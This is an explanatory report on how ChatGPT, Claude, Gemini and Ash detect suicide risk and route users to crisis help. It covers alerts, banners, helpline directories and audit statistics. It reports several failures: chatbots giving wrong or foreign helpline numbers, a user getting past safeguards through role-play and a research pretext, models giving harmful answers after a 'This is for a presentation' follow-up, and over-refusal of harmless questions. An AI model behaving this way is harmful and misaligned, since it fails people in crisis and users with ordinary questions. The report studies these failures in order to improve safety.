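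In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems team, also told Platformer that the company was exploring ways to connect people with mental health experts. The safeguards OpenAI listed in May 2026 did not include such a network.

### Alerts to parents

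OpenAI launched alerts to parents in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. A parent and a teenager must first link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, but the other has to accept it. If ChatGPT's systems later detect signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push notification, unless they have opted out. Parents do not get access to the conversation, but they are notified if the teenager unlinks the accounts.

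OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that some alerts will be false alarms, but that it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. In effect, OpenAI has chosen a fairly low threshold for alerts. A false alarm probably leads to an awkward conversation in most families, but it could harm a teenager whose parents are part of the problem.

The alerts are also not immediate. When the parental controls launched, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that parents could expect alerts hours after a conversation was flagged.

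Many families never link their accounts. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that unlinked teenagers still get the version designed for their age group, but their parents receive no alerts. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that few families benefit from parental controls, since many find them confusing or never turn them on. It bases this mainly on how such controls have worked on social media.

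In the assessment described earlier, Common Sense Media's testers found between July and September 2026 that linking the accounts did not guarantee an alert either (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, Los Angeles Times). The group rated the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Tests like these cannot show which step failed. The classifier may have missed the messages, in which case OpenAI needs better software. Or reviewers may have read them and decided that a new account with almost no history did not show acute distress, in which case the reviewers need different instructions. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many teenagers' conversations its software flags and how many of those lead to an alert.

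### Trusted Contact

OpenAI began to offer Trusted Contact, its equivalent for adults, on 7 May 2026. It works like this:

1. The user opens ChatGPT's settings and names one adult, such as a friend or relative. They must give an email address and can add a phone number.
2. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, the user can choose someone else.
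3. If monitoring software later detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to begin.
4. Trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the staff agree that there may be a serious safety concern, the contact receives a brief notification. It gives only the general reason and asks them to check in, without any details or transcripts of the chat.

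OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* promises that unless users see the warning, staff will not review the conversation and nobody will notify their trusted contact. The warning gives users a chance to reach out to that person first, which may be easier than explaining themselves after an alert. It also gives them a chance to stop typing, and some may remove their contact, which users can do at any time.

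The published trigger for an alert has narrowed. At launch, OpenAI referred to users who may have discussed harming themselves, but the help page mentions only suicide. If reviewers follow the new wording, non-suicidal self-injury alone would not lead to an alert, even though past self-injury is one of the most reliable signs of future suicide risk.

An hour is slow compared with Crisis Text Line and Cerebral, which typically respond to urgent messages within minutes. The hour covers only the staff review. The contact, who may be asleep or at work, then still has to notice the notification. OpenAI warns people not to rely on the feature alone and says it is not an emergency service or crisis response system.

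OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly about suicide and find out whether the person is thinking of acting soon. It also suggests offering to contact a crisis line together and staying while the person calls or texts. This is close to what a QPR gatekeeper does, and a contact who follows the advice turns ChatGPT's cold referral into a warm handoff.

If the contact can't reach the person, OpenAI suggests trying another way to get in touch or asking somebody else to check on them, and calling emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. This leaves the decision about active rescue to the contact, who knows less about the conversation than OpenAI's reviewers do. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, but they may well feel responsible anyway.

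### How many people it can reach

Trusted Contact works only for people who have set it up, and many users don't seem to know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked into how ChatGPT tells people about it. She, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a notice about it. Her colleague Megan Lim then created a new account and saw no mention of it during setup.

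When Lim asked about the feature by voice, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app and didn't confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee corrected it. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, told NPR that Trusted Contact was not available in voice conversations but the company was working on it. In typed conversations, she said, ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who appears to have suicidal thoughts and significant emotional distress.

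NPR's test involved only a handful of people, too few to show how often ChatGPT mentions the feature. But a suggestion made during a crisis comes late, because the feature stays off until the contact accepts, which can take up to a week. Raila told NPR that OpenAI had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures.

Low adoption could easily limit the feature more than imperfect detection does. As an invented example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 at-risk adults have a trusted contact, the software flags 90 of them, and reviewers send alerts for 72. Perfect software and reviewers would raise the number of alerts from 72 to 100. With the existing software and reviewers, doubling the number of people who have a contact would raise it to 144.

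### Clinicians' reasons for and against

Whiteside tried Trusted Contact for NPR and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. Earlier in 2026, she and her colleagues had run focus groups with people from their peer support programme, who have lived with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. The participants wanted something much like Trusted Contact, which would let them choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly, to turn to when the thoughts became overwhelming. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, makes a similar argument in OpenAI's announcement. The association worked with OpenAI on the feature.

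Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, called the trusted contact feature "kind of a small step in the right direction". She would like OpenAI to offer it to all users before they are in an emergency. She also pointed out that a person can get around it by using another account, and that it could cause more stress if the friend doesn't accept the invitation. Her main objection is that it leaves the responsibility with the user. She would rather companies worked with services such as 988, so that a trained person could join the conversation and offer help.

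Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that Trusted Contact will appeal to people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Many of them see themselves as a burden, so they may not want to name anybody. A trained clinician can help a patient identify suitable people, and Lockman does not think a chatbot can replicate this. She still sees the feature as another opportunity for human connection.

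Whiteside and Lockman seem to have different users in mind. The feature suits people who already know that telling someone helps, such as the members of Whiteside's groups. It will probably help much less when someone hides their distress from everyone, as Sophie Rottenberg did. Others will avoid it because they fear what a friend or the police might do.

Asking every new user for an emergency contact, as a doctor's office does, would probably help with both Wilcox's first point and Lockman's. People would decide whether to name someone before they came to see themselves as a burden, and naming someone would not feel like admitting that something was wrong. Some would skip the question, but they would still learn that the feature exists. This change would not bring a trained person into the conversation, which is what Wilcox most wants.

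### Calling the police

OpenAI treats danger to other people differently from danger to oneself. In August 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, but its reviewers could refer cases that involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

The company does not appear to have changed this policy for adults. In April 2026 it said it notifies law enforcement about imminent and credible risks to others. For adults at risk of self-harm, it described referrals and the coming trusted contact feature but did not mention reports to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so some could be self-harm cases, but the new measures it announced with the figure concerned violence.

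Teenagers may be an exception. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it was still working out when to contact law enforcement or other emergency services. The example it gave was an imminent threat to life when it could not reach a parent.

OpenAI has good reasons to be cautious about involving the police. If it requested an active rescue for 1% of the estimated 1.2 million at-risk users each week, it would make 12,000 requests a week worldwide. Crisis Text Line made about 200 a week in early 2020, and only after a counsellor had talked with the person. OpenAI describes its reviewers as assessing conversations, not talking to users, so they would be acting on weaker evidence. Calling the police might also drive away people who confide in a chatbot because they are afraid of the police.

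But under the current approach, a reviewer may conclude that an adult is about to attempt suicide and be able only to notify the trusted contact, who might not see the message for hours. OpenAI could adapt the exception it has considered for teenagers so that staff call emergency services for adults only when the risk appears imminent and the trusted contact has not responded. That would mean far fewer than 12,000 calls a week, and OpenAI could explain the rule when people set up the feature so that they could decide whether to accept it. Lawmakers may make this choice for companies, since some have begun to make alerting others a legal duty.

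## Claude and Gemini: crisis banners and helpline directories

Claude and Gemini use the most common design, which is simpler than ChatGPT's Trusted Contact. When a classifier's score passes a threshold, the app displays a crisis banner with contacts from a directory of helplines. The app doesn't alert anyone, so the user has to contact a helpline themselves.

Saltz and Leibowicz point out that search engines have shown crisis numbers for more than a decade. A chatbot also writes a reply, so the user may get two referrals at once, one from the banner and one from the model, and they don't always match.

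A crisis banner shown by mistake does little harm, because anyone can dismiss it in a second. Companies can therefore set a low threshold for showing one, even though most of the people flagged may not be at risk. Messaging a relative about each of them would be unacceptable. The more serious errors are failing to show a banner to someone in crisis and giving someone a helpline number they can't use.

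### Claude's banner

In December 2025, Anthropic described a small AI model that scans conversations in Claude's consumer app. It flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's published protocol also covers people who ask how to help someone else in distress.

It is worth having the classifier cover fiction because people in crisis sometimes disguise their questions. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got around a chatbot's safeguards while actively suicidal by using role-play and claiming to be a student doing research. A classifier that ignored stories would raise fewer false alarms, but it could miss people like him.

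The banner lets users chat with a trained person, call a helpline or look up services in their country. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, they may also see a link to a safety plan tool from Koko, a nonprofit that builds free mental health tools. The plan takes about five minutes, requires no account and is available in nine languages. Koko does not see the conversation with Claude. Anthropic suggests that users make the plan when they feel steadier, but also mentions doing it while they wait for a helpline to answer.

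Once a user has seen the banner, it does not appear again for about two hours. This avoids nagging people, but it could hide the banner when someone needs it. A user might dismiss it while writing a short story, then start writing about their own life an hour later, and they would have to rely on Claude's reply or find the directory themselves. Anthropic could fix this by letting a sharp rise in the classifier's score override the two-hour pause.

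The same help page addresses some of the fears that keep people away from crisis lines. It says that helplines generally don't contact anyone else unless a responder believes there is an immediate, serious safety risk, and that using the resources doesn't affect a user's Claude account. Few people will read a help page in the middle of a crisis, so a sentence of this reassurance in the banner might help more.

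Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. If someone mentions being younger, its software flags the account for review, and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. A 16-year-old who confides in Claude could therefore lose access to it shortly after being referred to a helpline. In describing the policy, Anthropic does not explain what happens to a minor who is in crisis at the time.

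Outside testers at Common Sense Media (2026) tried Claude with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. When they signalled a crisis, Claude displayed resources that included a way to call or text 988 directly from the app. It maintained its response when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

### How well Claude replies

Anthropic's published test results cover the model's replies, not the classifier. The company's December 2025 account doesn't include the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't tell how many people at risk never see a banner.

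The easiest test uses a single message that shows clear risk. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's latest models in December 2025, responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. A harder test simulates a conversation over several messages, in which Claude has to, for example, ask clarifying questions and offer resources without being overbearing. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of these conversations, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1.

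Anthropic also took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared as feedback, and asked newer models to continue them from the middle. Older Claude models had handled some of these conversations badly, and a model has difficulty correcting a bad start because it tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. This is encouraging for long conversations, where OpenAI found that its own safeguards could weaken.

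Later results don't form a clean trend. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety), gives scores of 94% for Claude Mythos Preview and 64% for Opus 4.6 on conversations about suicide and self-harm. It would be odd if Opus 4.6 were really that much worse than Opus 4.5, which scored 86% earlier. The summary mentions updated graders that check for crisis referrals, so the 64% and 86% probably reflect different standards.

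In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.3% of single messages that might indicate risk. The figure was 100% with the system prompt, the instructions that Claude's consumer app adds before each conversation. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic defines a harmless reply as one that did not facilitate the requested harm. By that definition, a kind reply with no helpline number, or with the wrong one, could still pass.

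### Gemini's panel

Google used to end the conversation more abruptly. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz wrote that its policy was to stop the conversation and redirect users to crisis resources when a prompt was very likely to concern suicide or self-harm.

Google announced a new version two months later. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a redesigned panel headed "Help is available", which Gemini shows when a user may need information about mental health. If the conversation suggests a possible crisis related to suicide or self-harm, a simpler panel gives the user one-touch options to call, text or chat with a crisis line, or visit its website. In the United States, the panel directs users to 988, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards*. Gemini's replies then encourage the person to seek help.

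The new panel stays available for the rest of the conversation. This seems better than Claude's two-hour pause, because someone who ignores a helpline at first may be willing to try it half an hour later. But the announcement contains no figures on how often Gemini misses a crisis or how many people use the panel.

The redesign came as a growing number of lawsuits alleged that Google, OpenAI and other companies had designed chatbots that lead users to self-harm, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. At the same time, Google's charitable arm promised $30 million over three years to help crisis lines around the world expand. It makes sense for companies that send people to crisis lines to share the cost.

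### How a directory chooses a helpline

Claude's banner takes its listings from ThroughLine, which also supplies ChatGPT and maintains a network of verified helplines and other services in more than 170 countries. The listings depend on the user's location: someone in the United States or Canada might see the 988 helpline, someone in Britain might see Samaritans, and someone in Japan might see Life Link.

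A helpline in the person's country also has to be open, offer support in their language and have a channel they can use. Suppose a country has five helplines and three are closed at 3 a.m. Of the other two, one takes only phone calls, and the other answers texts but only in the national language. A recent immigrant who doesn't know that language and can't talk aloud without waking their family has no suitable option. The directory then has to relax one of its conditions, and it should show which one. Showing a closed line would be the worst choice, because the person would find out it was closed only after trying it.

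The detected location can also be wrong. A VPN, which people often use for privacy, can make a device appear to be in another country. Someone in London whose VPN is set to New York may get American numbers even if the directory works correctly. Asking "Are you in the United States?" above the number would be an easy way to catch this.

Listings also go out of date. The Verge's *Apps don’t provide reliable help for suicide prevention* (2019) reported on an analysis that found crisis numbers that didn't work in six apps. Paying a specialist to check listings should reduce such errors, but a mistake in a shared directory could reach the users of several chatbots at once.

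Most banners also offer much the same help whatever the severity. *Suicidal ideation & self harm detection in conversational AI*, a guide for developers by ThroughLine specialists Eisenberg and Pienaar, sets out four levels of risk and matches them to different responses. A banner could do this by listing emergency services first for someone at imminent risk and a text line first for someone with passive suicidal ideation. But it would then depend much more on how accurately the classifier rates severity.

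### A test from London

In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* (December 2025), Robert Hart, a reporter for The Verge, described testing chatbots from London. Hart told each one about struggling recently and having thoughts of self-harm, and asked for the number of a crisis line.

| First response | Product |
| --- | --- |
| Suitable UK services | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| US crisis lines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a question about location | Claude, Character.AI, DeepSeek |
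| US numbers only | Earkick, Therachat |
| The US 988 line | Ash |
| Refusal, with a referral to an international association | Grok |
| Refusal, with no referral | Meta AI |
| A cheerful reply about its own name | Replika |

Only two of the 11 products gave a suitable answer at the first attempt. Others did better once they had Hart's location. But the chatbots from Meta and Anthropic correctly identified the location when Hart asked, so at least two of the failures were not due to missing information. Grok and DeepSeek replied that they had no access to location data. The experts Hart consulted said a chatbot without that data should ask where the person is before offering a number.

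Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told Hart that an unsuitable referral could leave someone more dejected and hopeless. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at a company that supports college students, said that people in acute distress may not have the energy to troubleshoot and may give up. She recommended a few local text, phone and chat options with clickable links.

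This test was one message sent by one reporter a year ago. Meta blamed a technical glitch and fixed it before the article appeared. But researchers at Wroclaw Medical University found similar problems in a larger study, in which they sent chatbots increasingly worrying messages based on the Columbia scale. The university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that more than half of the chatbots gave only marginally sufficient answers, the rest gave inadequate ones, and the biggest problem was getting the correct emergency number. The study covered 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, Scienceline reported.

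Chatbots may give unsuitable referrals partly because they ask too few questions. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave seven chatbots and 17 licensed therapists the same two scripted scenarios, one of which led to suicidal ideation. The therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times on average, compared with 3.4 for the chatbots, which made more than twice as many suggestions as the therapists. The models were from May 2024, and current ones may well ask more. Asking first, as the therapists did, would improve referrals because the right service depends on where someone is and whether they can talk aloud.

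### When the banner and the reply disagree

When a banner appears, its helpline number is more reliable than one in the model's reply, because the banner copies the number from a maintained list. A model without access to such a list writes whatever number its training makes most likely, and much of the online writing about suicide prevention is American. That probably explains why so many chatbots gave someone in London 988, the US crisis line.

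A model's knowledge can also be out of date. CrisisTalk, a publication about crisis care, found that ChatGPT's voice mode gave the old number for the US lifeline instead of 988. The old number still works, so this error was harmless. In November 2025, Futurism tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by posing as a person threatening suicide. Rufus offered encouragement and often referred the tester to a hotline, but frequently gave the wrong number.

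The model is better at almost everything else. It can respond to what the person has said, ask why they are reluctant to call, and suggest a text line if they are afraid of being overheard. It may also recognise a crisis the classifier has missed. But sometimes the model doesn't reply at all. In early 2025, Hepburn's *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* reported that a user who messaged Claude about being suicidal received only a notice that they had reached a message limit until 1 p.m. A banner could still appear in such cases if the company ran its classifier on messages the model never answers.

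When Hart tested the wellness app Ash again in December, its reply still recommended the American 988 line, but a pop-up box now offered suitable British services. Someone in distress would have to work out which to trust, and might well try 988 because it seems to come from whoever they have been talking to.

Companies could avoid this by having the app look up suitable services and add them to the model's instructions before it replies. The reply and the banner could then name the same line. If the lookup failed, the model could ask for the person's country instead of guessing.

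### Claude inside other companies' apps

Other companies build products on Claude through an API, an interface between two pieces of software. Anthropic's published protocol describes crisis detection only in its own consumer app. A developer who wants a crisis banner in another product has to add one and give the model suitable instructions.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some ways at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the consumer app's system prompt had largely fixed the problem. An app without similar instructions would not have benefited from that fix.

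The difference appears small in the September figures for Fable 5.1. About seven in every 1,000 replies to risky single messages failed the test without a system prompt, and none failed with it. However, Claude refused 0.45% of harmless requests on the subject with the system prompt, or roughly one in 220, and none without it. Anthropic noted that the system prompt was especially helpful in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm.

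Users of a study aid or a customer service bot may not know which model it runs on or whether its developer has added a crisis banner. Anthropic could reduce the risk that someone in crisis sees no banner by including its classifier and a connection to ThroughLine's directory as a standard part of the API, switched on unless a developer has a good reason to turn them off.

### How the laboratories compare

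Saltz and Leibowicz compared what the main AI companies had published about suicide and self-harm as of February 2026. They did not rank them.

| Company | Published approach, February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic (Claude) | A classifier that triggers a crisis banner |
| DeepSeek | No policy on self-harm in its terms of use |
| Google (Gemini) | A safety filter, then crisis resources without further conversation |
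| Meta (Llama) | A classifier that developers can use to block harmful replies, with banners also left to developers |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Supportive replies, exercises to calm the user, and access to crisis lines |
| xAI (Grok) | A ban on promoting self-harm, with crisis resources that reportedly appear inconsistently |

Most of the companies agreed that chatbots should show crisis resources and disagreed about how much else they should say. But published policies don't reliably predict what users get. In Hart's test two months earlier, DeepSeek at least offered crisis lines, while Meta AI offered nothing until Hart removed the mention of self-harm.

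Saltz and Leibowicz found that no company connected at-risk users directly to human support, and this is still true of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Google's one-touch panel has since removed a step in reaching help, and ChatGPT can now alert a friend or relative, but none of the three brings a counsellor into the conversation.

Claude and Gemini could adopt one part of a warm handoff without sharing any data by staying in the conversation while the user contacts a crisis line. When Hart repeated the request to Replika, it gave British crisis lines and offered to "stay with you while you reach out". Claude and Gemini could also ask whether anyone had answered and, if not, suggest another service.

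## Ash: missed cases and false alarms in real conversations

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have described how their systems detect a crisis, but not how many people those systems miss. Slingshot AI, the New York company that makes the wellness app Ash, has published much more. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) searched 20,000 real conversations with Ash and found three cases where someone mentioned suicide or self-harm and received no crisis resources. The first version of the paper appeared in January 2026, and a later revision added more comparison models and a random sample of 600 conversations.

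### Two layers of detection

Ash has two separate ways of detecting risk. One is the conversational model that writes its replies. Slingshot trained this model on de-identified psychotherapy data and expert-annotated examples to recognise suicidal thoughts and self-injury and refer the user to 988 or a local equivalent.

The other is a classifier that reads the user's messages but not Ash's replies. A fast model first turns the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings, and uses them to pick out messages that might be relevant. A slower language model then checks those messages to rule out false alarms. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a crisis banner and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

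The classifier does not control what Ash writes, so the banner can appear while the conversation continues. This suits someone who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago, because they see where to get help and can keep talking with Ash about what happened.

A second layer helps most when it catches what the other misses. One user had taught Ash a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages because they did not explicitly mention either. The conversational model interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

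### Ash against general-purpose models

Stamatis and colleagues also ran four published test sets on Ash and six general-purpose models. They tested Ash's conversational model without the classifier or the banner, and gave none of the models a system prompt in the main comparisons, so the results compare the models rather than the products people use.

Two of the test sets no longer distinguish between models. All seven models scored close to 100% at handling plainly unsafe requests and at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards by rewording a request over several messages.

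The other two produced large differences. One measures how often a model directly answers the 30 questions about suicide from the RAND study by McBain and colleagues. The other measures how often a model gives a harmful answer to prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The researchers gave each model each prompt 100 times, then followed up with "This is for a presentation."

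| Model | Direct answers to suicide questions | Harmful answers on suicide and self-harm | Harmful answers after the follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ash | 11% | 0.4% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 44% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 29% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19% | 13% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 8% | 11% |
| Kimi K2 | 27% | 13% | 58% |

Ash gave the fewest harmful answers, but adding a one-sentence follow-up removed most of its lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between Ash and Gemini 3 Flash was then no longer statistically significant.

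Ash's low rate of direct answers is harder to interpret. When a user said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Ash answered directly 93% of the time, more often than any other model. But when someone asked for the best online resources for a person with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly only 25% of the time, compared with 74 to 100% for the others. It also usually avoided harmless questions, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash could be avoiding questions indiscriminately. This is a weakness in a handoff, because someone who asks where to find help, perhaps for a friend, should get an answer.

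### How the audit looked for missed cases

The researchers drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. A language model screened each conversation four times and flagged any sign of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If Ash's classifier had already detected the risk, the researchers counted the conversation as handled, because the user would have seen a banner. Two psychologists read the remaining flagged conversations, and a third settled disagreements.

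| | September | December | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| No suicidal thoughts or self-injury found | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-injury confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

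In September, a conversation went to clinicians for review if the judge flagged it in any of four readings. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the researchers required a flag in at least three of the four. The share of reviewed conversations that turned out to be false alarms fell from 84% to 49%.

Raising the threshold does not seem to have left many missed cases undetected. In September the judge flagged all three missed cases at least three times, so the December rule would have found them too. Another 318 September conversations had only one or two flags, and none of them was a missed case.

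All three missed cases involved non-suicidal self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash persuaded the user to commit to contacting a person but gave no helpline. It recommended 988 two conversations later. In the third, Ash calmed a user's urge to self-harm without offering resources, and the user thanked Ash and wrote that the urge had gone away. This user had received resources a week earlier and received them again three days after this conversation.

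In January, Stamatis and colleagues described these three as edge cases more than true misses. The revision counts them all as misses, which is the better practice because a company that decides afterwards which misses count could always bring its total down to zero.

### Three missed cases and their denominators

The same three cases produce very different error rates, depending on what they are divided by.

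| Failures | Rate | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 20,000 | 0.015% | All sampled conversations |
| 3 of 800 | 0.38% | Conversations the judge flagged |
| 3 of 80 | 3.75% | Confirmed cases the classifier missed |
| 0 of 318 | 0%, at most 0.94% | September conversations with one or two flags |
| 0 of 600 | 0%, at most 0.5% | Random sample |
| 0 of 6 | 0%, at most 46% | Confirmed cases in the random sample |

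Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the 0.38% failure rate, but its denominator of 800 includes 264 conversations in which psychologists found no risk, so Ash could not have failed in them. Their methods section defines the main measure as a share of confirmed cases, which would give 3.75%. That figure is probably too high, since it leaves out cases the classifier caught. If all 456 conversations the classifier detected were real cases, Ash failed in 3 of 536, or 0.56%. No clinician checked those 456, so the rate among known cases could be between 0.56% and 3.75%.

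None of these rates covers cases that the judge overlooked. To look for such cases, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had concluded. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six.

When a study finds no failures among n cases, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n (the "rule of three"). Here that limit is 3/600, or 0.5%, but nearly all of the 600 conversations involved no risk. Only 1% involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, so a system that failed half of the people at risk would also have an overall failure rate of 0.5%. With only six relevant cases, the failure rate among people at risk could still be as high as 46%.

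The paper also estimates that the full 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and 5.5 failures, after allowing for cases the judge might have missed. The estimate assumes that Ash failed at the same rate in the missed cases as in the ones the judge flagged. That seems optimistic, because Ash and the judge are both language models and may miss the same indirect wording.

The random sample also gives a rough estimate of how many cases the classifier misses on its own. If 1% of all 20,000 conversations involved risk, there were about 200 such cases, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them, or 40%. If all 456 conversations it detected were real cases, it missed only 15%. The range is wide because the sample contained only six cases, but either rate would be too high for a product that relied on the banner alone. The conversational model offered resources in 77 of the 80 conversations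 the classifier missed.

### How far to trust the audit

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot. The other two are at Northwestern University and New York University, and Slingshot helped fund the New York University author's research. Slingshot employees also helped decide how to sample the conversations and what to count as a failure. Outsiders cannot check the labels because the conversations are too private to publish. The numbers could still be right, and the revised version reports several unflattering ones.

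The sample may not be typical of Ash's users either. It includes only people who agreed to share their data for research, who may trust the app more than others do. It also leaves out conversations with fewer than three messages, so it would miss someone who wrote that they wanted to die, got a poor reply and closed the app.

An AI judge also makes errors. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compared an AI judge with explicit rules on 294 exchanges with mental health chatbots. The judge gave the same verdicts on every run, but it marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as needing one. When asked only whether a resource was present, the same model found one in 54 of those 55. Because a judge can repeat the same error on every run, having one read each conversation four times, as Slingshot did, catches only errors that vary between readings.

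In *Chatbot Safety*, Insel (2026) called the January results reassuring but pointed out that nobody knows whether the judge missed episodes of self-harm or suicide. Insel is a psychiatrist who used to direct the US National Institute of Mental Health.

Even a perfect score would show only that Ash displayed crisis resources, not that anyone used them or was able to. In the London test described earlier, Ash gave a British user the American 988 line, and the audit could have counted that conversation as a success.

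### Clinicians disagree about the labels

Every error rate depends on someone's judgment of which conversations involve risk. In the Ash audit, the two psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, or 97%. Other researchers have found much less agreement.

In one test, five clinical experts independently labelled 200 segments of real conversations from a mental health chatbot for suicide and crisis risk, and they disagreed substantially. The researchers then gave a language model five versions of its instructions, each meant to make it flag segments more readily than the last. Across the five versions, the share of at-risk segments it missed fell from 87% to zero, while false alarms rose. Most of the model's errors were on segments the clinicians had also disagreed about.

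When experts disagree about a segment, no one can show that the classifier got it right. If three of five clinicians see a risk, a flag counts as correct by majority vote, but it would count as a false alarm if one of the three changed their mind. A maker could report results separately for cases where the experts agreed. Errors on those cases would be clear failures, while errors on the rest would partly reflect a choice about how cautious to be.

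How much experts disagree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), four experts sorted messages into types of mental health crisis and reached an average kappa of 0.553, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated the quality of chatbot replies, and their agreement was only 0.087 to 0.295 on a similar scale. They disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm.

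AI judges show a similar pattern. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 assess 3,000 items. For only 6.8% of items, the models disagreed about whether a crisis was present, but they disagreed far more about how well the chatbot had responded. The models also applied different thresholds, which nobody had chosen. Claude flagged 16.2% of the items and GPT-5 flagged 10.7%.

This probably explains the 97% in the Ash audit. The psychologists only had to decide whether a conversation mentioned suicide or self-injury and whether Ash gave crisis resources, not how severe the risk was or whether the reply was good. These narrow questions make the audit more reliable, but they also mean the results don't show whether a referral was thoughtful or clumsy.

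Stanford researchers (2026) say that averaging the experts' ratings does not give a reliable answer, and they want developers to make use of the disagreement instead. Clearer instructions may help more. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians used a structured rubric, VERA-MH, to rate simulated conversations about suicide, and their agreement was 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.70. A shared rubric can make ratings consistent without making them correct, but it lets people see and argue about the standard.

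### Why most flags can be false alarms

In the random sample, the judge flagged 11 conversations, six of them correctly, for a positive predictive value of 54.5%. It wrongly flagged only five of the 594 conversations without risk, so its specificity was 99.2%. The same judge's positive predictive value would be much lower where risk is rarer.

In the earlier example, 1,500 of a million users are at risk. If the classifier's sensitivity were 95% instead of 90%, with specificity still at 99%, it would flag 1,425 of those people and miss 75. But it would still raise 9,985 false alarms, so the positive predictive value would stay at about 12%.

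Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 999 and raise the positive predictive value to about 59%. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because the false alarms come from the much larger group. Even if the classifier caught all 1,500, the positive predictive value would rise only to 13%.

Verily, a health technology company, built a crisis filter that reached 99.0% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity on 1,800 simulated messages, according to *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025). If it performed equally well on the million people above, about 16% of those it flagged would be at risk. For Slingshot's judge, the figure would be about 15%, even if it missed nobody at risk.

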